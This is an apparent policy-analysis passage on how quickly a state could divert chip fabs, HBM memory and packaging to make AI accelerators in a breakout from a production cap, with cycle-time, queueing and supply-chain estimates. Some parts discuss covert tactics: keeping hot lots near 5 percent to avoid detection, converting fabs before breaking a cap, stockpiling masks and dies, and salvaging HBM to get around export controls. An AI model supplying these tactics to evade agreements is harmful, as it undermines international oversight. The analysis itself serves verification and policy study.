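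The other steps have not sped up as much. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, a 2026 discussion among specialists, the lithographer Harry Levinson called inspection and repair the biggest technical bottleneck. Technicians have to find a defect, confirm it, repair it and confirm the repair, and they may repeat these steps many times. Glen Scheid of Micron added that EUV masks take longer overall. Before starting an EUV order, the shop must map the flaws in the blank plate so that the pattern can avoid them.

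The eBeam Initiative, an industry group, has surveyed mask makers about how long they take to produce and ship one mask. Figures published in 2017 ranged from about 7 days for a 28-nanometre mask to about 13 days at the 16- and 20-nanometre nodes. Semiconductor Engineering reported that in the 2019 survey, masks for nodes from 7 to just under 11 nanometres took 11 days on average.

That average is now seven years old, and multi-beam writers have spread since then. But writing a mask takes only hours, and EUV masks need extra work. In a 2022 eBeam Initiative poll, 70 percent of industry experts expected EUV masks in 2024 to take longer than the most advanced optical masks took at the time of the poll, according to Semiconductor Digest (2022). In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics said that delivery time had become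 a bigger concern than cost for many customers. Eleven days remains a reasonable working figure for an advanced mask, though it could be too low for the hardest EUV layers.

### From one mask to a full set

A modern chip needs dozens of masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* reports that sets for nodes from 7 to just under 11 nanometres averaged 76 masks in the eBeam Initiative's 2017 survey. Some sets later exceeded 100 because optical scanners needed several masks to print one fine layer. EUV scanners can often print such a layer with a single mask, and an industry executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* says EUV has reduced the number of masks.

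Making 76 masks one after another, at 11 days each, would take 836 days. But mask shops work on many at once. While one plate is in inspection, another can be in the writer and the software can be preparing a third. If writing sets the pace, a simple formula gives the time for the set:

set time ≈ T + (n − 1) × w / k

Here T is the turnaround for one mask, n is the number of masks, w is the writing time for each and k is the number of writers working on the set. With T at 11 days, n at 76 and w at 10 hours, the calculated times are:

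| Writers working on the set | Time for all 76 masks |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 42 days |
| 4 | 19 days |
| 10 | 14 days |

These times assume that the shop has enough inspection and repair equipment to keep up with its writers. If it doesn't, the set will take longer, and buying more equipment would take time. Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to American regulators, gives lead times of a year or more for some imaging and inspection machines.

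The fab can start as soon as the first few masks arrive, because it uses the set in order over the weeks that a wafer spends on the line. Photronics says customers sometimes require the first several layers within 24 hours of sending their data. Its orders typically ship within one day to three weeks, although the backlog for some products can stretch to two or three months. Much of its business is in older, simpler masks, so a day would be optimistic for an advanced accelerator. One to two weeks before the first wafer seems more realistic, if the mask shop gives the order priority. A late mask can still hold up every wafer waiting for that layer.

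A state in a hurry could have its accelerator's masks made first, particularly if the fab's owner also runs the mask shop. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make masks for their own leading-edge chips. Other chipmakers buy masks from independent firms such as Photronics and Tekscend, and many companies with their own shops also use outside suppliers.

### Could a fab do without masks?

An electron beam can also write a pattern directly onto a wafer without a mask, but this is much slower than optical printing. A scanner shrinks the mask's pattern fourfold in each direction, so one printed field on the wafer has a sixteenth of the pattern's area on the mask. If writing time is proportional to area, a machine that needs 10 hours to write a mask would need about 38 minutes to write a field. A 300 mm wafer has roughly 80 times the area of a field, so one layer on one wafer would take about 50 hours. By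 contrast, Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017 that optical scanners could print 275 wafers an hour.

At that rate, writing 76 layers on one wafer would take 3,800 hours, or more than five months. Writing the 76 masks takes only 760 hours, and the fab can then use them for thousands of wafers. IMS had about 50 multi-beam writers in the field by around 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*. If all of them could write on wafers, together they would finish about 115 wafers a year, enough for a few thousand of the largest accelerator dies before any losses.

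This calculation is rough because mask writers aren't built to handle wafers, and a purpose-built machine would perform differently. But the gap is wide enough to rule out direct writing for making large numbers of advanced accelerators. Direct writing could still help a design team test a small circuit, or replace a few masks on a handful of wafers. In another eBeam Initiative survey, in 2017, only 18 percent of the experts expected chipmakers to use conventional direct writing for any step of volume production by 2021.

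### Testing and correcting the first chips

When the first wafers of a new design come out of the fab, engineers check whether the chips work, how fast they run and what share of them are usable, which is called the yield. Software can work around some faults, but others require a design change and new masks.

Fabs build chips from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and then adding metal wiring above them. If engineers can correct a fault in the wiring, they replace only the masks for the affected metal layers. A fab that has kept some wafers with finished transistors can add the corrected wiring to those and save weeks. If the fault is in the transistors, engineers must replace masks for the lower layers, and the fab must start new wafers.

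The technology journalist Anton Shilov estimates that finding a fault, fixing it and producing the corrected chip takes around three months. A complicated chip may need several rounds of correction. Shilov cites reports that Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor had 500 bugs and went through about a dozen versions, five of which involved changes to the transistor layers.

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators needed such a correction in 2024. Nvidia unveiled them in March and sent samples to customers in the quarter that ended in July. On 3 August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that design flaws would delay the chips. On 28 August, Nvidia announced that it had changed the GPU mask to improve yield. According to Fierce Sensors, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the change was complete and had not affected the chip's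 functions.

In October, Huang said that the chip had worked but a design flaw kept the yield low, and that the fault was entirely Nvidia's (TechCentral, *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help*, 2024). Nvidia didn't publish the technical details, but according to Shilov, it had to modify the top metal layers and the bumps, the tiny solder contacts that connect the die to its package. The transistor layers could therefore stay as they were.

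The public dates don't show when Nvidia began the repair, so we don't know exactly how long it took. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC discovered the flaw late in the move to production. The reported delay of three months or more fits Shilov's rule of thumb. Nvidia still had to make chips with the new masks, and in August it expected to begin ramping up production in the fourth quarter.

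Reaching a good yield can take much longer than correcting one fault. Futurum estimates that advanced nodes now need about a year from tapeout to a commercial yield, compared with three to six months at older nodes. A company that has to make a profit may wait for a commercial yield, but a state in a breakout needs working chips and can accept a low yield if it has wafers to spare. At half the normal yield, it would need twice as many wafers for the same number of accelerators, but it could start months earlier. Nvidia similarly produced some low-yielding Blackwell chips to meet demand and accepted a lower profit margin, according to TechPowerUp.

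## How long does a wafer take to pass through the fab?

At a normal pace, a wafer for an advanced chip spends about three to four months in the fab. A state that already has its masks still has to wait most of that time for its first accelerator die. It can shorten the wait, but mostly by making fewer wafers or delaying other chips.

### The loop that builds each layer

The wafer goes through much the same loop of cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching for each layer of a chip. In lithography, a scanner exposes a light-sensitive coating called resist, and developer fluid washes away part of it. An etching machine then removes the deposited film from the bare areas, and another machine strips off the remaining resist. Technicians measure samples along the way to catch errors.

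Without EUV, the finest layers need repeated exposures, depositions and etches. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017 that one such sequence could involve 60 operations, and that an advanced logic chip took 600 to 1,000 steps or more in total. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave a figure of up to 1,400 in 2021, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) mentions about 5,000. Chips have become more complex, but the totals also depend on what counts as a step.

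Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month might have 50 scanners and 40 etching machines. If each wafer needs 75 masks, it visits the scanners 75 times, and each time it may have to wait behind wafers at different stages of production.

### Days per mask layer

Engineers estimate cycle time, the days from a wafer's first step to its last, by counting masks:

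cycle time ≈ number of mask layers × days per layer

In 2017 the Berkeley professor Robert Leachman told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and that the best took 0.8. The magazine projected that a five-nanometre chip made without EUV scanners would need about 100 layers, and therefore take about 100 days.

TSMC did use EUV for N5, on more than ten layers, and each EUV exposure replaced about four older ones. The design-software company Cadence puts the total at 70 to 75 masks. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* estimated 75 to 80, compared with more than 110 without EUV. For 75 masks, the rule gives:

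75 × 1 = 75 days

75 × 1.5 = 112.5 days

In 2021, the research firm SemiAnalysis put N5's cycle time at about three months (*TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*), which works out at 1.2 days per layer. The engineering website EmbeddedRelated compared published figures and preferred a range of 1 to 2 days per layer, probably towards the upper end. But 2 days per layer would mean five months for N5, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure. N5 may also have become faster since 2021, because cycle times usually fall as a process matures.

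Figures for newer nodes are scarcer because fabs keep their cycle times secret. SemiAnalysis expected N3 to take much longer than N5 but gave no number. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said at the time that N3 would enter volume production in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because the wafers took so long to finish. For two-nanometre chips, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) cites a typical figure of 120 days from Rapidus. Rapidus is selling speed, so it has a reason to make its rivals look slow. But 120 days is also within the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 range of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

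| Process | Normal cycle time | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| N5 | About 90 days | SemiAnalysis, 2021 |
| N3 | Perhaps 90–120 days | Inferred from the other two |
| Two-nanometre | About 120 days | Rapidus, 2025 |

### Little's law

Cycle time also follows from how full the fab is. Little's law, a result from probability theory, holds for any line that runs steadily:

cycle time = work in process / output rate

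In an example from the equipment maker KLA-Tencor, a fab has 12,000 lots (boxes of wafers) in progress and finishes 4,000 a month, so each lot takes three months.

The law can also be used to estimate how many unfinished wafers a fab contains. Global Semi Research reports that TSMC's Fab 15B in central Taiwan produces 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day at full load. If each wafer takes 90 days, the fab contains 405,000 to 450,000 unfinished wafers.

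A company's "days of inventory" gives a rough check on cycle time. It is the value of the company's inventory divided by its daily cost of sales, which is Little's law applied to money instead of wafers. TSMC reported 80 days for the first quarter of 2026, 87 for the second and 82 for the third, and attributed the second-quarter rise mainly to its new two-nanometre process. These figures are consistent with wafers spending months in the fab, but they are not cycle times, because they cover all of TSMC's nodes and include raw materials and finished goods.

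### What happens when the fab switches products

A fab can switch from phone processors to accelerators on the same node without stopping. This is possible because its control software stores a list of masks and machine settings, called recipes, for each product and processes each lot of wafers using the list for that product.

The fab can't switch wafers that are already in the line. Once it has etched the first layers of a phone processor into a wafer, no later mask can turn that wafer into an accelerator. Some companies keep half-made wafers that they can finish as different products. Pericom Semiconductor, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, could complete such wafers in as little as five weeks. This works only for designs that share all their lower layers, and a phone processor and an accelerator do not.

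Suppose a fab makes 25,000 wafers of phone processors a month with a cycle time of 90 days, and from 1 January it starts only accelerator wafers. It still produces 75,000 wafers of phone processors by the end of March. The first accelerator wafers come out around 1 April, and the fab then makes 25,000 of them a month. An enrichment cascade, by comparison, settles within a day or two.

### Why wafers spend most of their time waiting

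Waiting is the biggest part of cycle time, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Queues form because machines break down, some lots take longer than others, and lots arrive in bunches. A machine that is almost always busy has little spare time to clear its queue, so lots wait longer there than at a machine with plenty of idle time.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait at a single machine if lots arrive at random:

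wait = s × u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2

Here s is the average time to process a lot, u is utilisation (the share of the time that the machine is busy), and c measures how much processing times vary. If every lot takes exactly as long as the next, c is 0. If the standard deviation equals the average, c is 1. For a machine that takes an hour per lot, the formula gives:

| Utilisation | Wait if times never vary (c = 0) | Wait if times vary widely (c = 1) |
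|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 80% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 9 hours |
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 19 hours |
| 99% | 49.5 hours | 99 hours |

Raising utilisation from 90 to 99 percent increases output by a tenth but makes the wait eleven times as long. Real waits are shorter, because a fab usually has several interchangeable machines for each step and software to schedule the lots. As the fab fills up, though, they rise in the same way.

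Fabs accept long queues because idle machines are expensive. In a comment on the 2017 article, a reader who calculates fab cycle times wrote that good fabs often aim for a cycle time of two to three times the theoretical minimum. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, an N5 wafer with a 90-day cycle time would need only 30 to 45 days of processing.

### Giving some lots priority

A fab can move a hot lot to the front of every queue, so that it waits only for the lot already on the machine. The time it saves comes at the expense of the other lots. For the machine in the table at 90 percent utilisation, with widely varying times, the standard formulas for priority queues give:

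| Share of lots that are hot | Average wait, hot lots | Average wait, other lots |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.9 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 20% | 1.1 hours | 11.0 hours |
| 50% | 1.6 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 32.1 hours |
| 100% | 9.0 hours | – |

The average over all lots is nine hours in every row. If every lot is hot, no lot finishes sooner. In practice, hot lots can also reduce output, since a fab may keep a machine idle until a hot lot arrives.

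Priority would still be useful in a breakout. A state that cared only about accelerators could make half its lots hot and let the phone processors wait. In a covert breakout, it might do better to keep the share small. If 5 percent of the lots were hot, the others would wait only about 4 percent longer, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In a fab making 25,000 wafers a month, 5 percent is 1,250 wafers, enough for tens of thousands of the largest accelerator dies before losses. By the rough estimate above, those wafers could be ready in little more than 30 to 45 days instead of 90.

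### Running the fab below capacity

To speed up every lot at once, a fab has to start fewer wafers. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation can run at raw processing times, with almost no queues. This lowers the rate of output, but for months the fab may still have finished more wafers in total than a busier one, because its first wafers come out sooner.

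Take a fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month at 90 percent utilisation, with a cycle time of 90 days, of which 30 are processing. If waiting grows in proportion to u / (1 − u), as in the formula, the totals since the first accelerator wafer entered the line are:

| Utilisation | Cycle time | Finished by day 90 | By day 180 | By day 365 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90 days | 0 | 75,000 | 229,000 |
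| 80% | 57 days | 25,000 | 91,000 | 228,000 |
| 70% | 46 days | 29,000 | 87,000 | 207,000 |
| 50% | 37 days | 25,000 | 66,000 | 152,000 |

On these assumptions, a state that wanted as many accelerators as possible within six months would run its fab at about 80 percent of capacity. By then it would have about a fifth more wafers than at 90 percent, and after a year only slightly fewer. A commercial fab with steady orders gains much less from finishing its first wafers early, so its normal cycle time is a poor guide to how quickly a state in a hurry could finish wafers.

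The calculation leaves out the phone-processor wafers already in the fab, which would still fill the queues when the switch began. In an open breakout, the state could take these wafers out of the line, losing up to three months' output of phone processors. Most machines would then be free when the first accelerator lots reached them, even if the fab was starting wafers at its full rate, and queues would build up only behind those lots. In a covert breakout, the missing phone processors could reveal the switch.

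### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Even a hot lot can't move through the fab faster than its processing time allows, and part of that time is spent waiting. Leachman pointed out that exposing a wafer takes about a minute, but that 45 minutes may pass before the robot can take the lot away, because all 25 wafers have to go through. Other machines, such as some furnaces, process many wafers together, and those wafers then queue for a scanner that exposes them one at a time.

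Rapidus, the new Japanese foundry, plans to process wafers one at a time at every step. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, it promised a cycle time of 50 days for two-nanometre chips and 15 days for hot lots, according to van Gerven. By Little's law, a fab making 25,000 wafers a month would contain about 42,000 unfinished wafers with a 50-day cycle time and 100,000 with a 120-day one.

Rapidus's 15-day target is very demanding. If a wafer needs 1,000 steps, the target allows about 22 minutes for each, including transport. Leachman's full lot spends twice that long at one lithography step. Single-wafer processing might make the target possible, but Tom's Hardware notes that it uses machines less efficiently. Rapidus would therefore need more machines for the same output. TSMC doesn't seem to be planning a similar change.

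Rapidus has so far shown only that its line can make working transistors. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports that Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and had good results from test transistors by 10 July. The article calls this 12 days, but the dates are 24 days apart. That is quick, but engineers can measure transistors before a wafer has all its wiring, and wafers on a lightly loaded pilot line hardly have to queue.

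Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reported in 2026 that Rapidus had published no yield figure and had made public claims only about its prototype's electrical characteristics. It also says that early customers are understood to have received a design kit in the first quarter, which conflicts with Futurum's account. Production should begin in the second half of the financial year that starts in April 2027, at about 6,000 wafers a month, and rise to 25,000 within a year. It won't be clear until then whether Rapidus can keep to 50 days with a busy fab, so 50 days is still a target, and a breakout estimate for an existing fab should not rely on it.

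### Converting a fab to another node

A switch takes longer if the accelerator is designed for a different node from the one the fab runs. TSMC is now converting five-nanometre tools in Tainan to three-nanometre work, because demand for three-nanometre chips exceeds its capacity. Wei said in April that this conversion was continuing (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He confirmed this in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and, according to a Chinese transcript, again in October (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

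Tom's Hardware reports that N3 reuses 85 to 90 percent of the tools for N5, so a fab converting from one to the other can keep most of its equipment. Even so, Saleem, in *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines*, cites a Taiwanese report that TSMC expects to take 6 to 12 months to convert lines from four nanometres, a version of N5, to three. Global Semi Research describes a similar project at Fab 15B, meant to add 25,000 three-nanometre wafers a month within a year.

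Much of the delay comes from the remaining tools. A fab can't finish a wafer if it lacks the machine for even one step, so it has to obtain, install and test the missing ones. It may also need more of the machines it already has. SemiAnalysis expected N3 to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer, compared with a little over ten EUV layers reported for N5, so the same scanners can handle far fewer N3 wafers. It estimated that ten EUV scanners would support about 15,000 N3 wafers a month.

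TSMC also has a less drastic option, which Wei called "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3. If a machine suits more than one node, a fab can use it for whichever product is short of capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Fab 18 in Tainan has four production units for N5 and four for N3, and TSMC has made this easier there by giving them more equipment in common. TSMC has not said how long it takes to reassign a machine. A site that already runs both nodes could presumably expand N3 production sooner than one that first has to introduce N3.

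After a conversion of 6 to 12 months, the first wafers need three or four months to pass through the line. The fab would therefore finish them 9 to 16 months after conversion begins, although a fab that converts in stages could finish some wafers earlier. Building a new fab would take much longer. Wei puts construction at two to three years and the ramp to full production at another one to two.

A state with an N5 fab and an accelerator design for N5 would therefore have little reason to convert the fab during a breakout. If its only accelerator design was for N3, it would have to convert the fab to N3 or redesign the chip for N5, and either could take about a year. But it could convert the fab beforehand without breaking a cap on accelerators, since N3 is also used to make chips for phones and cars. Once the converted line was making N3 phone processors, switching it to accelerators would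 again take only one cycle time.

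## How much time do memory, packaging and testing add?

Turning a finished processor wafer into working accelerators normally takes another two to three months if the HBM is already at the packaging plant. If a memory maker has to start the HBM from bare wafers, the HBM takes longer than the processor, so speeding up the processor fab saves no time.

### From finished wafer to accelerator

In its *Methodology* for estimating chip production, the research group Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing the dies on a finished wafer and cutting them apart. The test keeps the packaging plant from wasting memory on defective processors.

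Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging and testing. The packaging plant mounts the processor dies and HBM on a densely wired base called an interposer, attaches the interposer to a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server, and tests the complete package. The HBM has to be there at the start, and if the packaging fails, the plant discards the processor and the memory together.

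Epoch AI assumes 10 weeks from finished wafer to shipped accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14. Another Epoch AI analysis puts die production about 16 weeks before shipment, but doesn't specify whether that counts from the start or the end of wafer processing. For chips in general, *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the trade association ECIA, gives 4 to 8 weeks for assembly and test.

Accelerators need more testing than phone processors. *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026) lists the stages: a wafer test, a final package test, a system-level test that imitates real use, and burn-in, which stresses chips with heat and electrical load to expose early failures. In one example, burn-in takes two hours, but the equipment can power only 10 of a wafer's 80 dies at once, so the whole wafer takes 16 hours.

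The main tester takes 30 to 60 seconds to test a phone processor and more than 20 minutes to test a Blackwell-class accelerator, according to Data Gravity's *The Chip Testing Bottleneck*. At 20 minutes each, 100,000 accelerators would keep 46 testers busy for a month. Even if engineers could adapt a phone-chip maker's testers, those testers would handle far fewer accelerators than phone chips in the same time.

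These tests take minutes or hours, but the schedule is weeks long. Much of the difference is presumably queueing and transport, so a state could save time by giving its accelerators priority. Yu (2026), of the test-equipment maker SEMICS, says manufacturers already leave out some tests or replace real burn-in with a virtual version. A state that could tolerate more failures in its data centres might cut testing further.

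Server makers then install the accelerators and test the complete racks. ASUS says setting up one rack's software takes about 30 minutes, but this happens after assembly, factory testing and delivery. Breakout time does not include any of this work.

### How memory makers build HBM

HBM consists of several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked on a base die that communicates with the processor. Copper connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run vertically through the dies and carry signals and power.

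*Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) describes how a memory maker builds an HBM stack. The maker etches holes into the DRAM wafer, fills them with copper, and adds wiring and solder bumps. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the back and adds bumps there too. After removing the carrier, it stacks the dies and encases them in a moulding compound.

Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and bond each layer with heat and pressure. SK hynix melts the solder in all the layers at once, which takes less time. With either method, one bad layer can ruin a stack. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) estimate the share of stacks that work by raising the success rate of one bond to the power of the number of bonds. If 99 percent of bonds succeed, 92 percent of stacks with eight bonds will work, but only 89 percent of those with twelve.

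Micron tells customers that changing a DRAM product takes about five months, according to Dolphin Research's *MU (analyst huddle)* (2025). Wafer processing takes 3 to 3.5 months and later work takes six to eight weeks, depending on the product's complexity. HBM is among the most complex products, and the research firm TrendForce estimated that it takes more than six months from wafer start to final packaging, according to TweakTown's *HBM supply growth estimated at 260% in 2024*. Five to six months is a reasonable working range for a producer that already has an HBM line.

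### Moving from ordinary DRAM to HBM

A company that makes both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and other DRAM can shift production between them without changing fabs. On the analyst call for its 2026 financial year, Micron said it runs both on the same lines, though HBM needs extra steps for its through-silicon vias (TSVs). As with processors, a shift in production affects only new wafers.

To make more HBM than its existing line can handle, a memory maker needs new machines to etch and fill the TSVs, grind the wafers, form bumps on both sides and bond the stacks. Patel and colleagues call the TSV tools the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity. If the plant has no room for the new machines, the wait is much longer because the memory maker needs a new cleanroom. Micron says that even after a new cleanroom opens, meaningful shipments take a few more quarters.

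HBM also depends on outside suppliers. In April 2025 Hanmi, a South Korean company that dominates the market for HBM bonders, withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants in a commercial dispute. Patel and colleagues judged that without the engineers, SK hynix would within months, if not weeks, have been unable to ship its main products. SK hynix also relies on TSMC for the base die of HBM4, the newest generation. A state that broke an agreement could lose such support even if its memory plants were within its borders.

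Conversion also reduces the total supply of memory. Micron estimates that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto, *Micron*, June 2026). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) also puts the ratio at about three, approaching four with HBM4.

Larger dies and lower yields explain much of the ratio. According to TrendForce's 2024 figures, HBM dies were 35 to 45 percent larger than DDR5 dies of the same capacity, and their yields were 20 to 30 percent lower. If the yield gap is relative rather than in percentage points, these differences imply a ratio of only 1.7 to 2.1, so either newer HBM is considerably harder to make or the older figures were too optimistic.

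A new generation of HBM also needs approval from the accelerator's designer. SK hynix supplied HBM3E samples in August 2023 and began mass production seven months later, in March 2024, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples*. A state could avoid this delay by using a memory design that already works with its accelerator.

### The critical path

The packaging plant needs both tested processor dies and finished HBM, but different companies can make them at the same time. The slower of the two determines when packaging can start:

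time to first accelerators = max(processor wafer + test and dicing, HBM) + packaging and final test

| Step | Normal time | Must it wait for the processor wafer? |
|---|---:|---|
| DRAM wafers for HBM | 3–3.5 months | No |
| Later HBM work, including stacking | 6–8 weeks | No |
| Processor wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | Yes |
| CoWoS, substrate and final test | About 8 weeks | Yes |

Suppliers can also make interposers and substrates while the processor wafers are in the fab. For an N5 accelerator with masks ready, the formula gives these calculated times:

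| Situation | Processor ready for packaging | HBM ready | First accelerators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HBM in stock, normal wafers | 97–118 days | Day 0 | 5–6 months |
| HBM in stock, hot lots | 37–73 days | Day 0 | 3–4 months |
| HBM started on day 0, normal wafers | 97–118 days | 150–180 days | 7–8 months |
| HBM started on day 0, hot lots | 37–73 days | 150–180 days | 7–8 months |

The hot-lot rows use the rough estimate of 30 to 45 days in the fab. Hot lots bring the first accelerators forward by about two months if HBM is in stock, but make no difference if it isn't. The memory maker could also give its wafers priority, though that would save less time if stacking were the bottleneck.

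A state that makes some accelerators under a cap already receives HBM for them, and could divert it to its first extra chips. But to keep producing at a higher rate, it would need more HBM and packaging every month.

### What phone-chip lines do not provide

A state that switches a fab from phone processors to accelerators gains processor wafers, but hardly any HBM or advanced packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American AI chip designers used about 90 percent of HBM by value and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic capacity.

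Suppose a fab starts 25,000 accelerator wafers a month, each with 60 large dies, and 60 percent of the dies work. At two dies per package, the fab could supply 450,000 accelerators a month. If each carries 192 GB of HBM, as Nvidia's B200 does, a year's production would need about 8.3 billion gigabits. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, so this fab would need almost a quarter of that.

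The fab's output would need a similar share of packaging capacity. In each package, two dies of 800 square millimetres and eight HBM stacks cover about 2,570 square millimetres, so a 300 mm interposer wafer has room for only 27 packages, even with no wasted space. The fab's output would fill at least 16,000 interposer wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and only 13,000 to 16,000 two years earlier.

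Chiam and colleagues calculated that a similar switch, diverting a quarter of the phone wafers planned for TSMC's N3 lines in 2026, would allow about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, but noted that these would also need memory and packaging. Their figure implies about six accelerators per wafer, compared with 18 in the example, perhaps because they allowed for the other N3 chips in Nvidia's systems. At their rate, the example fab would need about a third as much packaging and half as much memory.

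These shares are why a cap's effect on HBM and packaging plants matters. If the cap reduced accelerator production well below today's level, much of their equipment would stand idle, and a state that still had it could restart it during a breakout. If the agreement removed the idle equipment, the state could fill its fab with accelerator wafers and still be unable to finish most of the chips.

### How tight supplies were in 2026

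Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, as "tight but easing". Epoch AI estimates that capacity will be 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of this year.

HBM has become harder to get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported in May that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Micron now expects memory supplies to stay tight through 2028 and calls DRAM a greater constraint than processors or electricity. But Micron profits from scarce memory, and Chiam and colleagues saw TSMC's N3 wafers as one of the biggest constraints, with memory next. In both accounts, packaging is no longer the tightest limit.

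According to Chiam and colleagues, the smaller firms that can package accelerators include ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor, which Nvidia approached to package H200 accelerators for China. Intel offers its own packaging method, EMIB, which Google and Amazon are adopting to different degrees. A state without access to these firms would have to build its own packaging plant. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC sometimes has to bring new packaging to peak capacity within three quarters, but it starts building and ordering equipment while still developing the technology. A less experienced producer would probably take longer.

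China is trying to build both industries. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the memory maker CXMT to match Micron's TSV capacity by the end of that year, though with an older generation of HBM. They also reported that Chinese buyers were getting around export controls by importing HBM inside GPU packages and removing the stacks. Salvaged stacks could supply some memory without a five-month wait.

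### Accelerators without HBM or CoWoS

An accelerator can instead use graphics memory (GDDR), placed around the processor on an ordinary circuit board. Such a chip needs no interposer, because GDDR has far fewer connections than HBM. ECIA puts ordinary assembly and test at four to eight weeks, so the first accelerators could be ready four to five months after the wafers start. That would save about three months if the state would otherwise have to make HBM from scratch, but only about one month if it had HBM in stock.

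The saving depends on having a suitable design. The circuits that connect to memory are part of the processor die, so an accelerator designed for HBM can't use GDDR without a redesign and new masks. A state might instead use an existing PC graphics processor, if the agreement left such chips uncapped or the state was openly breaking it.

The chip would also have much slower memory. Hsu gives a bandwidth of 1,024 to 1,254 GB per second for one HBM3E stack, which has 1,024 data lines. A GDDR5 chip, an early competitor to HBM with 32 data lines, reached 28 GB per second, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack would take at least 37 GDDR5 chips. Newer graphics memory is faster, but TrendForce (2026) still describes HBM's bandwidth as far higher.

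Lower memory bandwidth slows some tasks more than others. When a language model writes an answer, the accelerator must read the model's weights from memory again for each token, or piece of text. Patel and colleagues explain that memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this phase, called decode. With a quarter of the bandwidth, an accelerator would therefore write at roughly a quarter of the speed. It would slow down less during prefill, when the model reads the prompt, because it can process many tokens together. SemiAnalysis links Nvidia's development of Rubin CPX, a specialised accelerator, to this difference.

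A state short of HBM could also put less of it in each accelerator. Micron says customers are already doing something similar, choosing to ship as many processors as possible with the memory they can get. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM and the older H100 has 80 GB, so the memory for 100,000 B300s would be enough for 360,000 accelerators with 80 GB each. This wouldn't make the first accelerators ready any sooner, and each could hold only a smaller model or a smaller part of a large one.

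## Which preparations would shorten the switch?

A state that already has HBM and the masks for its accelerator still waits five to six months from its first wafer to its first working chip. It could do much of that work before it breaks any rule. The table gives the time to the first accelerators after each kind of preparation, calculated from the stage times for N5. Except in the last row, the calculation assumes that HBM is in stock and no lots get priority.

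| Preparation | What it removes | Time left |
|---|---|---:|
| None, not even a design | Nothing | 17 months or more |
| Design and masks in storage | Design and mask making | 5–6 months |
| Wafers that need only their upper layers | Most of the time in the fab as well | 2.5–4 months |
| Tested dies in storage | Everything before packaging | About 2 months |
| Full-strength dies sold as weaker chips | Depends on how the maker limits them | Days to 3 months |
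| Permitted chips that already suit AI | The whole switch | None |

### A finished design and stored masks

Having a finished design saves a state a year or more, and having the masks as well saves another week or two.

One mask set, with a single mask per layer, could in principle supply a large fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month. A scanner running at 275 wafers an hour prints one layer on that many wafers in about 91 hours. In practice, the operator would want spares in case a mask is damaged, and a set that has already produced working chips, since a flaw like the one in Blackwell could delay production by about three months.

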